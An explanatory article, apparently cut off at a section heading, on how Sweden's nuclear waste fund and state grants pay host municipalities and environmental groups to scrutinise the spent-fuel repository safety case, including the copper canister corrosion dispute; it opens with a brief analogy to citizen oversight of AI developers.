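# Public funding for host municipalities to hire independent experts on nuclear waste

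## Why a host municipality may need experts of its own

Spent nuclear fuel and some other radioactive wastes stay dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. Many countries plan to put them permanently in a repository, a facility deep underground, which has to be built on some municipality's land. The organisation that designs and builds the repository, the implementer, also writes the argument that it will be safe. The local council then has to decide whether to accept the repository, often with no geologist or corrosion chemist on its staff. In several countries, public money or money collected from the nuclear industry has paid for councils, counties, local committees or environmental groups to hire their own technical experts. People who want citizens to help oversee artificial intelligence face a similar difficulty, since AI developers write much of the evidence about the safety of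 their own models.

### The repository and its safety case

A repository has two functions, containment and isolation (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, *The Nature and Purpose of the Post-closure Safety Cases for Geological Repositories*, 2013). Containment means keeping the radioactive atoms, or radionuclides, inside the waste, its packaging and the facility. Isolation means keeping the waste away from the soil, water and air that people use. After closure, the repository must do both without depending on guards or monitoring, because later societies may lose the interest or the ability to maintain them. Its designers may rely on archives and warning markers for a few centuries at most.

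A corrosion experiment can run for a decade or two, but a repository must contain waste for thousands of times longer, so nobody can test its long-term safety directly. Scientists have indirect evidence, such as natural uranium deposits that have stayed in place and very old groundwater that has hardly moved, but they must still extrapolate. The US regulation *40 CFR 191.24* states that proof in the ordinary sense "is not to be had", so the agency in charge looks for a "reasonable expectation" of compliance instead.

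Instead of a test, the implementer offers a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the repository will be safe over the required period. The argument starts from the repository's barriers. *Exploratory what-if analysis of some debated canister failure modes* (Strömberg, Sonnerfelt and Öberg, 2019) describes the Swedish design, in which a copper canister holds the fuel, a layer of bentonite clay (the buffer) surrounds the canister, and about 500 metres of crystalline rock lie above.

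The next step is to develop scenarios, which are simplified accounts of how the repository might change. A French safety case from 2005, which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency uses as an example, had five. In one, everything worked as designed. In the others, the seals failed, the containers failed early, somebody drilled into the repository, or all the safety functions partly failed together. Modellers then turn each scenario into equations and often run them many times, drawing uncertain values at random from a plausible range. The result is a radiation dose to a person, or the risk from that dose, which the implementer compares with a legal limit.

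In Sweden the limit is a risk. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (2009) requires that the yearly risk of cancer or hereditary harm to a representative person in the most exposed group stay at or below one in a million. Its rules convert dose to risk at 7.3 per cent per sievert, the unit of radiation dose, so the limit works out as:

0.000001 ÷ 0.073 per sievert ≈ 0.000014 sievert, or about 14 microsieverts a year.

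Calculation alone cannot determine how much risk people far in the future should bear, and other countries have chosen different limits from Sweden's. For Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the EPA (2008), the American environmental regulator, set a limit of 150 microsieverts a year for the first 10,000 years and 1,000 microsieverts a year after that, up to a million years. In Britain, the HPA, then the government's health protection agency, recommended a yearly risk limit of one in 100,000, ten times the Swedish figure.

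### From a failed canister to a dose

The implementer in Sweden is SKB, a company owned by the nuclear power producers. Its safety case for Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar, relies on experts' judgement, for example in assessing how a canister could fail, radionuclides could move through clay and rock, and a person could be exposed.

The canister's copper shell is 50 millimetres thick, and sulphide in the groundwater slowly corrodes it. Strömberg and colleagues report SKB's estimate that the shell loses at most a few nanometres a year while the clay buffer is intact. At five nanometres a year, it would last ten million years. But meltwater from a future ice sheet might reach the repository and wash the clay away. The rate in the worst-placed hole could then rise to about 700 nanometres a year, enough to corrode through the shell in some 70,000 years. The risk therefore depends heavily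 on whether and when dilute water reaches the repository, and how many holes it reaches. Specialists have to judge that from models of ice ages and fractured rock. They also have to judge which kinds of failure to consider, which became the subject of the Swedish dispute over the copper canister.

Once a canister has failed, radionuclides can move only slowly, by diffusion, through any clay still in place, but flowing water carries them off where the clay has gone. They then travel along fractures in the rock. SKB cannot map every fracture, so its modellers use statistical rules to generate artificial networks. SKB's *Post-closure safety for the final repository for spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark* (2022) uses three versions, each with a different assumption about how closely a fracture's size is correlated with how easily water flows through it.

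A lay reader may be surprised that, in the central corrosion case, the rock reduces the dose only by a factor of about three. This is because the canisters most likely to fail sit on the flow paths that retain the least radioactive material. The rock contributes more to safety earlier, by providing conditions in which few canisters fail.

The risk calculation also has to specify who is exposed. Nobody knows how people will live near Forsmark in 50,000 years, so the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority prescribes conventions. One of the calculations has to assume that the surface environment stays as it was when the implementer applied. If the exposed group is only a few people, such as a household drinking from a drilled well, the implementer may meet a limit ten times looser than if many people fish in and drink from a large lake. Where data are too thin, the authority's advice allows expert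 panels to help assess the uncertainties. The authority considers that an analysis can be highly credible for roughly the first thousand years, and that strictly comparing the calculated risk with the limit is no longer meaningful beyond 100,000 years.

SKB calculates a peak average dose of 0.2 microsieverts a year, about one-seventieth of the dose corresponding to the legal limit, which is about 14. Typical background radiation gives about 1,000. SKB's margin may well be sound, but a councillor who reads only the final figure cannot tell how much of it rests on measurement and how much on choices about things like meltwater, fractures and wells. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency regards calculated doses as indicators of how a repository performs, not as predictions of what will happen to anyone.

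### Who does what, and what a council can check

The implementer prepares the safety case and applies for a licence. The regulator, the state authority that supervises safety, reviews the application and advises the government, which decides. In Sweden the regulator is the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM), and a Land and Environment Court examines the same project separately under environmental law. The two do not always agree. SKB, the implementer, applied in 2011, and both bodies gave the government their opinions on 23 January 2018. According to SSM's *Final repository for radioactive waste and spent nuclear fuel*, SSM endorsed the application, but the court would accept it only if SKB supplied more documentation on the canister's durability. The government granted the licence in January 2022, on condition that SSM continue to review the project step by step before routine operation.

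Under the municipal veto, a repository normally needs the consent of the host municipality's council. Pettersson (2025), in *Development and implementation of stakeholder engagement strategies from a governance perspective*, notes that the law lets the government override a refusal if no willing municipality has a suitable site, though the government has said that it regards consent as a precondition for spent fuel. Östhammar municipality consented to both the spent fuel repository and the extension of an older repository for short-lived waste.

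Östhammar has about 22,400 inhabitants. Its mayor, Sjöberg, pointed out in *Östhammar and the Repository* (2024) that two of the municipality's largest private employers are the nuclear power plant and SKB. Presumably many of the residents who know most about nuclear engineering work for one or the other.

A council like this can still do a good deal without technical expertise. It knows the land and the people, and it can insist on plain summaries, full access to results and a clear account of who is responsible for what. *Stakeholder Involvement in Swedish Nuclear Waste Management*, by Elam and Sundqvist, describes the 15 conditions Östhammar's council set when it agreed to site investigations, including unlimited access to the findings. In later national consultations, the municipality pressed for an answer on who would be responsible for the repository after closure, and a 2020 amendment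 made clear that the state would be.

Checking the corrosion rate more or less requires an expert, and so does deciding whether three fracture models cover the real possibilities. The amount of material is another obstacle. SKB's report on the movement of radionuclides is one of 16 main references to the main safety report, each with its own supporting documents. In *Public Involvement and Participation in Site Selection for Spent Nuclear Waste* (2014), Berggren and Persson, who worked for Östhammar and for Oskarshamn, the other municipality SKB had investigated, doubted that any single expert understood the entire safety case in detail. They observed that laymen in government and on the council nevertheless make the final decision.

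### Who pays

Swedish law applies the polluter-pays principle, under which whoever causes environmental damage must pay to prevent and repair it. The Swedish government's *Nuclear Waste State-of-the-Art Report 2004* (2004) explains that this makes reactor owners responsible for nuclear waste, and that SKB does the work on their behalf. A related principle is that the generation that used the electricity should deal with the waste.

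A reactor earns money for some decades, but disposal costs continue long after it shuts. A waste fund therefore collects the money early, usually through a fee on nuclear electricity. Sweden's Nuclear Waste Fund (2025) is a government authority. The government appoints its board, including two members suggested by the companies that pay the fees. At a 2011 workshop, an SSM official explained how the fee was set (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, *Actual Implementation of a Spent Nuclear Fuel Repository in Sweden*, 2012). SKB estimated the future costs, SSM checked the estimate and proposed a fee, and the government decided. The fund then held a little over 5 billion euros. The state reviews every three years whether the money will be enough, according to the Swedish government's *Sweden's Eighth National Report under the Joint Convention* (2024).

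Most of the fund's money goes to research, building facilities and dismantling reactors. The fund also pays for the regulator's supervision, and it has paid for municipalities and environmental groups to take part. If outside scrutiny is part of handling the waste safely, then under the polluter-pays principle the reactor owners should pay for it, not the taxpayers of a small town. Sending the money through a public authority also means that the implementer does not fund its critics directly.

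### Three reasons for funding, and an objection

Capacity funding is money that lets a body without technical staff obtain its own expertise. One reason to provide it is to inform the host's consent, since a veto is of little use to councillors who cannot tell what they are agreeing to. Berggren and Persson describe the main goal of the municipal organisations as building up knowledge so that present and future councils would be ready for the decision. Sjöberg lists outside money for staff and for educating politicians among the things a host needs. On this view, the funding succeeds if the council understands the choice, even if its advisers never find a fault in the safety case.

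Others value the funding because new reviewers may find errors that everyone else has missed. The implementer and the regulator talk to each other for decades. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency recommends starting these talks early but warns that they must not compromise either side's independence. Outside reviewers have not grown used to the same assumptions. Pettersson, who works for SSM, credits Swedish municipalities and environmental organisations with defining questions for discussion and requesting further investigations. Raising questions is not the same as finding errors, though, so the strength of the argument depends on what funded experts have actually found.

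The remaining reason is trust. In Berggren and Persson's experience, people who ask whether a repository is safe want to know both whether the system looks sound and whether they can believe the experts. Both favour "stretching" the experts, which means holding forums where critics can put hard questions to the implementer and the regulator until the issue has been thoroughly tested. Independent money lets a municipality take part without being beholden to SKB. Berggren and Persson have some self-interest in this argument, since they wrote on behalf of municipalities that received the money. Greater trust also doesn't make a repository safer, and funding that reassured residents without improving the scrutiny would benefit the implementer.

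One objection is that the regulator, the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM), already does this work, so it is fair to ask what a consultant hired by a town of 22,000 could add. SSM has the staff, the legal powers and the access. Its review of SKB's application included independent modelling and outside reviewers. For SSM's *Reproduction of SKB's canister failure calculations* (2014), consultants reworked those calculations to show the assumptions behind them. When respondents to a national consultation and two of SSM's external experts suggested further ways canisters might fail, Strömberg and colleagues at SSM provisionally accepted the suggestions and estimated the consequences. The government had also asked for an international peer review, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Post-closure Radiological Safety Case for a Spent Fuel Repository in Sweden*.

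The municipalities have at times seemed to accept the regulators as their experts. A presentation by Oskarshamn municipality includes the line "The regulatory authorities our experts", and Östhammar advised relying on expertise for technical questions in a list of lessons for a Canadian audience. Elam and Sundqvist concluded that both municipalities had handed the key safety issues to SSM's two predecessors, SKI and SSI, as their "technological guardians".

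The regulator decides whether an application meets the regulations, but a council has to decide whether to live with the repository, which may raise questions that the regulations do not cover. Berggren and Persson wanted both a strong regulator and independent funding. When Oskarshamn's council agreed to site investigations in 2002, one of its conditions was that the regulators, SKI and SSI, summarise and evaluate the research that had come to different conclusions from SKB's.

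## Sweden: payments from the waste fund to municipalities

Östhammar and Oskarshamn have used money from Sweden's Nuclear Waste Fund since the 1990s to follow SKB's plans. The money has paid for officials, committees of local politicians, consultants and a great deal of public information. But Swedish law has always restricted it to particular tasks, and until 2025 those did not include giving the regulator the municipality's views on the safety case.

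### From public information to the veto

The government first offered the money in 1995, to municipalities that SKB had chosen for feasibility studies, an early stage in its search for a site. Elam and Sundqvist note that a change in the law confirmed the arrangement in 1996. According to the Swedish government's *Finansiering av kommuners medverkan i frågor om slutförvar* (2023), the bill behind the current rules, the 1996 provision covered only the cost of informing the public about spent fuel and nuclear waste. SKB had started looking for sites, and the government thought this was a special reason to provide information locally. It also accepted that municipalities had to study the subject before they could explain it. They could therefore charge the fund for following and assessing repository questions, to the extent needed to inform their residents.

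That allowance let the two municipalities build their own knowledge. Read strictly, it did not let them charge for writing an opinion and sending it to the authorities. The Financing Act of 2006, which still governs the fee on nuclear operators, kept the provision unchanged.

The extension of 2017 followed from the municipal veto. A Swedish repository needs approval under both the Act on Nuclear Activities, which deals mainly with safety, and the Environmental Code, which covers wider matters such as location, land use, transport and environmental effects. The veto exists only under the Code. The government reasoned that a council deciding whether to consent was carrying out part of society's review of the project, and that it would be illogical for the industry to pay for the state's part of that review but not the council's. After the extension, the fee covered the council's own review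 under the Code once SKB had applied. It did not cover opinions under the Act on Nuclear Activities, because a municipality can only comment under that law.

The fund paid the council to prepare its yes-or-no decision, which depended above all on safety, but not to comment in the proceedings where the authorities examined safety most closely. Östhammar municipality described the practical problem in its reply to a government consultation, *Remissvar promemoria om långsiktig finansiering av medverkan i slutförvarsfrågor* (2022). The documents for the two reviews overlapped, and the same few people informed the public and drafted the opinions, so someone had to work out which part of their time the fund could pay for.

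### What the two municipalities did with the money

Oskarshamn started a project called Local Competence Development in 1994, before the law existed. KASAM's *The Municipalities* (2004), a survey by a council that advised the government on nuclear waste, describes how the project was run ten years later. The municipal council acted as the client, and the executive board, which runs the municipality's daily business, acted as the steering committee. One official managed the project full time and another worked on it part time. Three experts assisted as consultants, and the project hired others as needed. It reported to the municipal council twice a year.

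Most of the work took place in four groups, which met just over 30 times in 2003:

- The safety group followed encapsulation, transport and disposal. Its chairman and three of its members represented political parties. The rest came from the local nature conservation society, the rescue services and the environmental health administration.
- The Misterhult group had about 15 members from the parish closest to the drilling. One of the nearest residents chaired it.
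- The municipality group consisted mainly of officials and dealt with planning, infrastructure and the local economy.
- The community group dealt with social questions and the decision-making process, with help from an environmental lawyer.

Each group also had to monitor some of the 13 conditions the council had set when it agreed to site investigations, with eight assigned to the safety group. This seems a sensible use of lay members, who can tell whether SKB or a regulator has answered a question even if they could not have worked out the answer themselves.

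Östhammar set up a lighter organisation. Seven politicians from six parties formed a preparatory group. A reference group of 29 added more party representatives, people from two neighbouring municipalities and three local associations. In 2003 the preparatory group met seven times and the reference group three times. KASAM read the minutes and got the impression that the preparatory group had not yet found reason to discuss whether the municipality should react to what SKB was reporting. According to Berggren and Persson, Östhammar broadened its organisation after SKB chose Forsmark in 2009, while Oskarshamn reduced its own. Östhammar later had a review group alongside the reference group.

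The best-documented questioning took place at a formal hearing that Oskarshamn's safety group held in September 2003. SKB wanted to extend its investigations to areas next to the Simpevarp peninsula, and the group called in both SKB and the authorities. Its members also asked who would be responsible for the repository after closure, whether later generations could retrieve the waste, how SKB would seal boreholes near the repository, and what those boreholes meant for the safety assessment. They asked what SKB meant by the "best site" and by a "sufficiently safe site". The distinction matters because a company can satisfy a regulator with a sufficiently safe site without having searched thoroughly for the best one.

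The council agreed to the new boundary the same month. The question about responsibility after closure remained open until a change in the law settled it in 2020. In April 2004 the safety group also prompted a joint seminar with Östhammar on alternatives to SKB's disposal method. SKB kept its method and in 2011 applied to use it.

Neither event was a full technical review, in which hired specialists rework part of the safety case. In their 2014 account of two decades of funded work, Berggren and Persson mention no such review by either municipality and no error found by a municipal consultant. This is weak evidence, because a seven-page conference paper could easily leave out a consultant's report. But they also say the money was mainly for information and for building up knowledge among the public and politicians. The only body they single out for having its own experts and expert board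 is MKG, an environmental group with separate funding. The experience of the Swedish municipalities is therefore better evidence that funding helps a host understand its decision than that it uncovers mistakes.

### The regulator's verdict and the vote of 2020

The two municipalities had said early on that they would rely on the regulators' technical judgement. At a conference in Stockholm in December 2003, the chairman of Oskarshamn's executive board, speaking for both, called the regulators "our independent experts". The chairman said it would be "completely decisive" that the industry could show the repository to be safe and that the regulators reached the same conclusion through their own review and analyses. According to KASAM, both municipalities also feared that government cost-cutting would leave the regulators without the money and competence to do this properly.

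In the same statement, the municipalities asked to be able to start any studies they needed for their decision, and insisted that local taxpayers should not have to pay for them.

Östhammar's council voted to accept the spent fuel repository in October 2020. By then the regulator, SSM, had endorsed SKB's application, although the Land and Environment Court had asked for more evidence about the canister. The vote is consistent with the 2003 position, in which the regulator judged the technical case and the municipality contributed questions, local knowledge and consent. The council had spent some 25 years learning about the project, so its vote cannot be put down to SSM's endorsement alone, but the municipalities' own accounts show no sign of a separate municipal finding on whether the canister would last.

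The funding probably did not fail by the municipalities' own standards, since they had asked for a strong regulator and the means to question it. But the Swedish record will disappoint anyone who expects a funded municipality to produce an independent review of the safety case.

### The gap after the government's approval

Under the 2017 rule, a municipality counted as a deciding body only until its council had consented and the government had ruled on the project under the Environmental Code. The government approved the extension of the repository for short-lived waste in December 2021 and the spent fuel repository in January 2022. These decisions ended the council's review and the right to be paid for it. *Långsiktig finansiering av kommuners och ideella föreningars medverkan i frågor om slutförvar* (2022), an environment ministry memorandum proposing new rules, explained that the fund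 would still pay for informing the public, and for any study needed to do so, but not for written opinions.

The municipality lost its funding for review just before more detailed evidence on the repository's safety was due. The government had licensed the repository on general and conceptual descriptions. Under the licence's stepwise review, SSM has to approve a safety report before SKB starts construction, another before trial operation and a third before routine operation, which is planned for around 2038. These reports contain more detail, and SSM uses them to check, among other things, whether the technical solutions work in practice.

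Östhammar had already asked the fund to pay for reviewing SKB's research programme, for opinions to SSM, for work on preserving information and for international activities. The National Debt Office, the state agency that decides on these applications, refused. Östhammar appealed to the government, which rejected its appeals in April 2019 and July 2021, saying the Financing Act did not cover such costs.

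SKB must present the research programme every three years on the reactor owners' behalf. It covers the canister, the surroundings of the repository and the properties of the rock. After the refusals, Östhammar declined to comment on the 2019 programme, citing a lack of money. The municipality was in dispute with the state over funding and had some interest in making a point, so this doesn't prove that it could not have afforded to comment. But it does show that a gap in the rules could keep the prospective host out of a review of research on the canister.

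Östhammar and Oskarshamn asked in November 2019 for payment at every stage up to the closure of the repository. The ministry set up an inquiry in June 2021, and its memorandum of July 2022 proposed new rules from January 2023. The law took effect on 1 July 2024 and applied to costs from 2025 onwards, after a gap in payments of almost three years for the spent fuel repository.

### What the 2024 law added and what it left out

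The new law added three tasks, all concerning the period after the council has consented. The table shows what applies to costs from 2025.

| Municipal task | Does the fund pay? | The government's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Informing the public, including the study this requires | Yes, since 1996 | Residents need local information |
| The council's review under the Environmental Code | Yes, since 2017 | The council decides whether to consent |
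| Following SSM's stepwise review and commenting on it | Yes, until routine operation | It concerns residents' safety and exceeds normal municipal work |
| Reviewing SKB's research programme | Yes | The industry must pay for an all-round examination of its research |
| Yearly consultations with SKB on local environmental matters | Yes | The meetings exceed normal municipal work |
| Opinions on a licence under the Act on Nuclear Activities | No | The municipality does not decide the matter |
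| Taking part in the court's permit proceedings under the Code | No | Normal municipal work, and a risk of one-sided payment of legal costs |
| Preserving information for future generations | Only as part of other paid tasks | Nobody has yet settled who will do what |
| Grants to local environmental groups | No | The 1996 provision was not meant for them |

The argument about legal costs starts from the rule that each side normally bears its own costs in Swedish court cases about environmentally hazardous activities. SKB is the applicant, and the municipality can take part as a party. If a fee on the nuclear industry paid for the municipality's side, the municipality might in effect be recovering its costs from SKB, while SKB could not recover anything from the municipality. The government did not call this unlawful, but said it could not rule out this view of the payment.

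Östhammar municipality replied that it understood the problem but thought the repository was complicated enough to justify an exception. It also pointed out that both it and Oskarshamn had received money for permit proceedings in 2022. Östhammar's application for that year had openly included legal support for a main hearing. To the municipality, the ministry therefore seemed to be reading existing law more strictly than before, although the ministry presented its position as a description of that law. The fund also pays the reactor owners' costs for disposing of their waste, but the bill does not discuss how far this covers SKB's own legal costs. It is hard to call payment to the municipality one-sided without knowing that.

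SKB plans a further repository, for long-lived waste. When it seeks a licence for this under the Act on Nuclear Activities, a municipality will again have to pay for its own opinions, because the new law excludes them too. One of the government's reasons was that this application should be no more complicated than the one for spent fuel, for which the municipalities had received no such money. This argument is rather circular, because the municipalities were complaining about that lack of money.

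SSM wanted the law to also provide money for preserving information and workable funding after routine operation begins. The government agreed that the public would still need insight then, but thought it would be enough to pay for public information and for reviewing the research programme, alongside the local safety boards, which already inform residents about nuclear facilities.

### Should anyone but the regulator review a safety report?

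During the consultation, SKB and another nuclear company, Sydkraft Nuclear Power, questioned whether anyone other than SSM should have the right to review a safety report in the stepwise review, because the task requires technical expertise. But both companies supported reimbursing the municipalities for the purposes that the ministry had described.

The objection has some merit, given SSM's staff and powers. If a council's consultants misread a model, they could cause needless alarm or waste the time of people looking for real faults. And because only SSM approves the reports, the purpose of a municipal review needs explaining.

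The government's reasons for the law amount to a reply to the companies, though it did not name them. It argued that the stepwise review would deal with safety matters of immediate importance to local people. A municipality with insight into the process could raise local safety concerns, help residents follow the review and give the decisions firmer support in the community. The work would be more complicated than what a municipality normally handles. The government therefore held that the industry should pay for it under the polluter-pays principle.

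This supports the municipality's right to take part but does not imply that it can match SSM. The bill's examples are similarly modest: a municipality might follow and assess the review, examine parts of the safety reports "from a local perspective" and write opinions, while respecting the secrecy of some material. The government also left the municipality's formal role undefined. In 2019 an official inquiry had proposed requiring SSM to consult the municipalities at each step, but the government was still considering this when it presented the bill.

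The companies' objection would be stronger if municipalities approved safety reports rather than only examining them. The law does not let a municipality approve or reject a safety report, so a poor municipal opinion cannot make the repository less safe unless SSM accepts it. A municipality can also hire the competence it lacks. The ministry considered the wording flexible enough to cover whatever work the municipalities did in connection with the review, which seems to allow for outside specialists. But the Debt Office could cite the emphasis on a local perspective to question a bill for, say, a full recalculation of canister corrosion.

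Östhammar has since taken part in the stepwise review. The municipality's progress report to its council, *Aktuellt i slutförvarsfrågan 2026-04-28* (2026), describes conditions that SSM proposed in late February 2026. They mainly concerned SKB's programmes for investigating the rock and adapting the repository to it, and the use of certain materials. One dealt with handling information before final closure. SSM asked SKB, the county administrative board and the municipality for comments, and the municipality submitted an opinion. Before 2025, it would have had no right to charge the cost of preparing that opinion to the fund.

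### One year's money

Municipalities plan their work and apply for the money the year before they need it. Östhammar's repository staff and politicians, for example, held a planning day on 18 August 2023 to decide what they would do in 2024, and based their application on the result. The Swedish government's *Förordning om ändring i förordningen (2017:1179) om finansiering av kärntekniska restprodukter* (2024), the ordinance that accompanies the new law, requires a municipality to apply to the Debt Office at least three months before the period the money is for. In practice, municipalities apply by the end of September for the following calendar year. The application must state which costs the money will cover.

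The Debt Office decides how much money the municipality can receive and what it can be spent on. The Nuclear Waste Fund then pays in advance, on the Debt Office's instruction. After the year ends, the municipality accounts for its spending, returns any unused money and may have to repay anything the Debt Office disallows. It can appeal to the government. SKB has no say in individual payments, but the government that hears the appeals also licensed the repository.

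The timetable suits this work poorly because a municipality has to respond to SKB, SSM and the courts, often without knowing when they will act. SSM's proposed conditions of February 2026, for example, came about five months after the deadline for that year's application. Reactor owners, by contrast, can apply each quarter and claim for costs they have already incurred. Östhammar municipality asked for similar flexibility in 2022, but the 2024 ordinance kept the three-month rule.

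Östhammar used to deal with the uncertainty by asking for more than it expected to need and returning what was left, often a fairly large sum. That became expensive when the authorities began applying to municipalities a rule that anyone who returns unused money must also compensate the fund for what the money would have earned. A cautious municipality now has a reason to ask for less, and it may start by cutting the reserve for experts it doesn't yet know it will need.

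The Debt Office took over the applications in 2018 and also checks how the municipalities use the money. One dispute concerned computers and software licences that Östhammar had bought with the fund's money between 2018 and 2021 for members of its reference and review groups. The Debt Office decided that the fund should cover only part of the cost for members who also held other municipal posts, and ordered a repayment. It then refused the municipality's requests for computers and licences for 2022 and 2023. According to Östhammar municipality's *Aktuellt i slutförvarsfrågan 2023-09-12* (2023), the government rejected the municipality's appeals on 27 April 2023 and called the Debt Office's way of dividing the cost reasonable and well balanced.

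The government has also become stricter about grants to local associations. The 1996 law was not intended to fund them, but municipalities routinely passed on small sums, and the government accepted this for a time. In 2021 it rejected such a claim from Östhammar, citing the law's original purpose.

The Debt Office decided on funding for 2026 on 8 December 2025. Östhammar municipality's *Aktuellt i slutförvarsfrågan 2026-03-10* (2026) reports that the office granted most of what the municipality had asked for but refused a cultural initiative and a book project. Östhammar appealed, and in March 2026 it was waiting for the government's ruling. These latest refusals concern outreach, and the dispute over computers concerned equipment. Only the earlier refusals, over the research programme and opinions to SSM, directly limited scrutiny of the repository, and the 2024 law has dealt with both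 for the stepwise review.

All this argument is about rather little money. The cap is SEK 10 million per municipality and year, roughly 900,000 euros, and only municipalities where someone is planning or building a repository can apply. The government estimated that the spent fuel project would cost about SEK 150 billion and take about 70 years from construction to closure. If two municipalities received the full amount in every one of those years, SEK 20 million a year between them, their share of that cost would be:

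(20 million × 70) ÷ 150,000 million ≈ 0.009, or about 0.9 per cent.

Actual payments vary considerably from year to year. The government kept the cap when it added the new tasks, and expected payments from the fund to increase marginally at most. The ministry had thought the existing amount sufficient, and it may have been right, since Östhammar has repeatedly returned money. The rules on what Östhammar could charge to the fund seem to have limited it more than the cap did.

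## Sweden: environmental groups and the copper canister

Östhammar and Oskarshamn left the technical judgement of SKB's copper canister to the regulator, SSM, but Sweden's environmental groups made their own. Between 2005 and 2023, grants paid for a small office in Gothenburg whose staff argued that SKB had not shown that copper would last. In January 2018 a court agreed with them, on the same day that SSM endorsed SKB's application. The government approved the repository four years later with the same canister, and the next government ended the grants.

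### Grants for the critics

In the autumn of 2004, environmental organisations set up two bodies to examine SKB's plans critically. One was the Swedish NGO Office for Nuclear Waste Review (MKG), which had two or three employees from March 2005 and included the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation among its members. The other was the Swedish Environmental Movement's Nuclear Waste Secretariat (Milkas), founded by the Swedish Anti-nuclear Movement and Friends of the Earth Sweden. One of these founders opposed nuclear power as such. Friends of the Earth switched to MKG in 2019.

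A main reason for the grants was that large membership organisations gave nuclear waste low priority, according to *Yttrande från Naturskyddsföreningen, Jordens Vänner och Miljöorganisationernas kärnavfallsgranskning (MKG) över Miljödepartementets promemoria* (2022). The state had to pay if it wanted them to take part.

To qualify, a group had to have at least 1,000 members or be an association of groups with 1,000 different members in total. Its members had to elect the board, and business could not be its main source of income. Svensk författningssamling (2018), Sweden's official statute book, capped funding at SEK 2.5 million a year for each group and SEK 3.5 million for all groups together, compared with SEK 10 million for a single municipality.

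The money came at first from the Nuclear Waste Fund. According to the Swedish government (Regeringen), the fund could not pay for anything the groups did more than twelve months after the licence application was announced. *Irradiated Nuclear Reactor Fuel Management in Sweden* (Goldstick 2019), a critic's account that grew out of a Greenpeace report, dates the announcement to 29 January 2016. The fund's payments therefore stopped in January 2017, about eight months before the court's main hearing.

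The cut-off suits the purpose named in the law, which was for the groups to comment on where the repository should go, but it makes little sense for a review of the safety case, because a hearing gives opponents their best chance to test the evidence. The state budget provided replacement funding from February 2017, so MKG still had its staff when the hearing opened.

SSM distributed both kinds of grant and checked how the groups used them. SSM's *Informationsblad om statligt stöd för arbete med använt kärnbränsle* (2021) gives the terms for 2022, when at most SEK 3 million was available. Groups could spend the money on salaries, premises and administration, on work on licence reviews and SKB's research programme, and on conferences to gain the knowledge they needed. They could also hire consultants, but for larger sums they had to explain what the consultants would examine. An authorised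 auditor had to approve the accounts.

There is little sign that SSM punished its critics by cutting their grants, though it could easily have done so. MKG publicly attacked SSM's position on the canister, and in 2022 the groups still described SSM as fairly flexible about what the grants could cover. They had more complaints about the National Debt Office, which had taken over the municipalities' payments. Goldstick also notes that the Swedish Agency for Public Management, which evaluates state activities, reviewed the grants and recommended in 2008 that they continue.

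None of this money seems to have gone to laboratory experiments. The groups describe MKG's work as licence reviews, consultations, written opinions, a newsletter, a large documentary website and contacts abroad. University researchers did much of the research on copper, and SKB and SSM commissioned or published many of the studies. MKG followed the research, presented it to the authorities and the court, and pressed for more.

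### Why SKB expected copper to last

SKB's predecessor picked copper in the 1970s because the metal resists corrosion well. Deposits of natural copper show that it can survive underground for geological ages, at least in some environments.

Oxygen in the air left behind in the repository will cause some corrosion of the copper at first. But other reactions in the clay and rock should use up the oxygen, leaving the copper in contact with oxygen-free water. To corrode in such water, copper would have to form a compound with part of the water and release the rest as hydrogen gas. The reaction stops once the hydrogen reaches its equilibrium pressure. According to standard data, that pressure is so low for copper's known oxide that the reaction should stop almost at once.

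Sulphide in the groundwater remains, and it corrodes copper even without oxygen. SKB estimates a corrosion rate of a few nanometres a year, because sulphide has to diffuse slowly through the clay to reach the canister.

### Hydrogen from oxygen-free water

In 1986 Gunnar Hultquist, a researcher at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm (KTH), reported that copper in pure, oxygen-free water gave off hydrogen. Hultquist, Peter Szakálos and a colleague reported similar results in 2007. They had measured far more hydrogen than the standard data allow, and the proposed explanation was a compound that those data leave out, copper hydroxide:

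Cu + H₂O → CuOH + ½ H₂

KTH researchers have calculated an equilibrium hydrogen pressure of about one millibar for copper hydroxide. In a repository, hydrogen would probably escape through the clay and rock before reaching that pressure, so the copper would keep corroding.

SSM later commissioned reviews of the evidence from two pairs of experts who disagreed. John Scully of the University of Virginia and Timothy Hicks of the consultancy Galson Sciences wrote one, and Szakálos wrote the other with Christofer Leygraf of KTH. SSM published both in *SSM's external experts' reviews of SKB's report on supplementary information* (Scully, Hicks and colleagues, 2019).

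Scully and Hicks describe two attempts to repeat the KTH work. Researchers at Uppsala rebuilt the original apparatus, which had two stainless steel chambers. Steel can hold hydrogen and release it later, so they first baked the chambers to reduce the hydrogen in them. They also polished and baked the copper. They did not find the high hydrogen levels reported by KTH. They then let the hydrogen escape, which should have kept any reaction going, but detected no oxide on the copper.

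In the other attempt, the Micans experiment, the copper sat in glass test tubes, which ruled out steel as a source of hydrogen. Scratched samples gave off a lot of hydrogen at first but soon stopped. The grade of copper that SKB plans to use also released hydrogen, but Scully and Hicks thought it reasonable to attribute this to gas already in the metal. SKB similarly attributed the hydrogen in the earlier results to the steel, and said that air had leaked in where researchers had seen rapid corrosion.

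In a first review (SSM 2012), Scully and Hicks had called the question unresolved and recommended more experiments. By 2019 they thought that research had exhausted the plausible scenarios. Their change of mind deserves some weight because it followed the kind of experiment they had asked for. They also admitted that many of the measurements were close to the instruments' detection limit, and that nobody had fully accounted for the hydrogen at every stage.

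Goldstick, by contrast, says that independent methods eventually confirmed Hultquist's results. Scully and Hicks list four later works that made similar claims, two of which SSM published, but they add that nobody has reproduced the high hydrogen pressures.

SKB also calculated what would happen if the reaction were real. It estimated a loss of 1 millimetre in a million years, and Scully and Hicks regarded the experiments behind this as giving a pessimistic upper limit. For a shell 50 millimetres thick, that means:

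50 mm ÷ 1 mm per million years = 50 million years.

Szakálos and Leygraf thought that copper hydroxide also forms inside the metal and could penetrate a canister within a few hundred years. As evidence, they cited copper that had spent seven years in an SKB test at the Äspö Hard Rock Laboratory, an underground research facility near Oskarshamn. The two estimates differ by a factor of roughly 100,000. With a gap this wide, one side has probably misread the measurements. The failed replications favour SKB on whether copper corrodes in oxygen-free water.

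### Two opinions on one day

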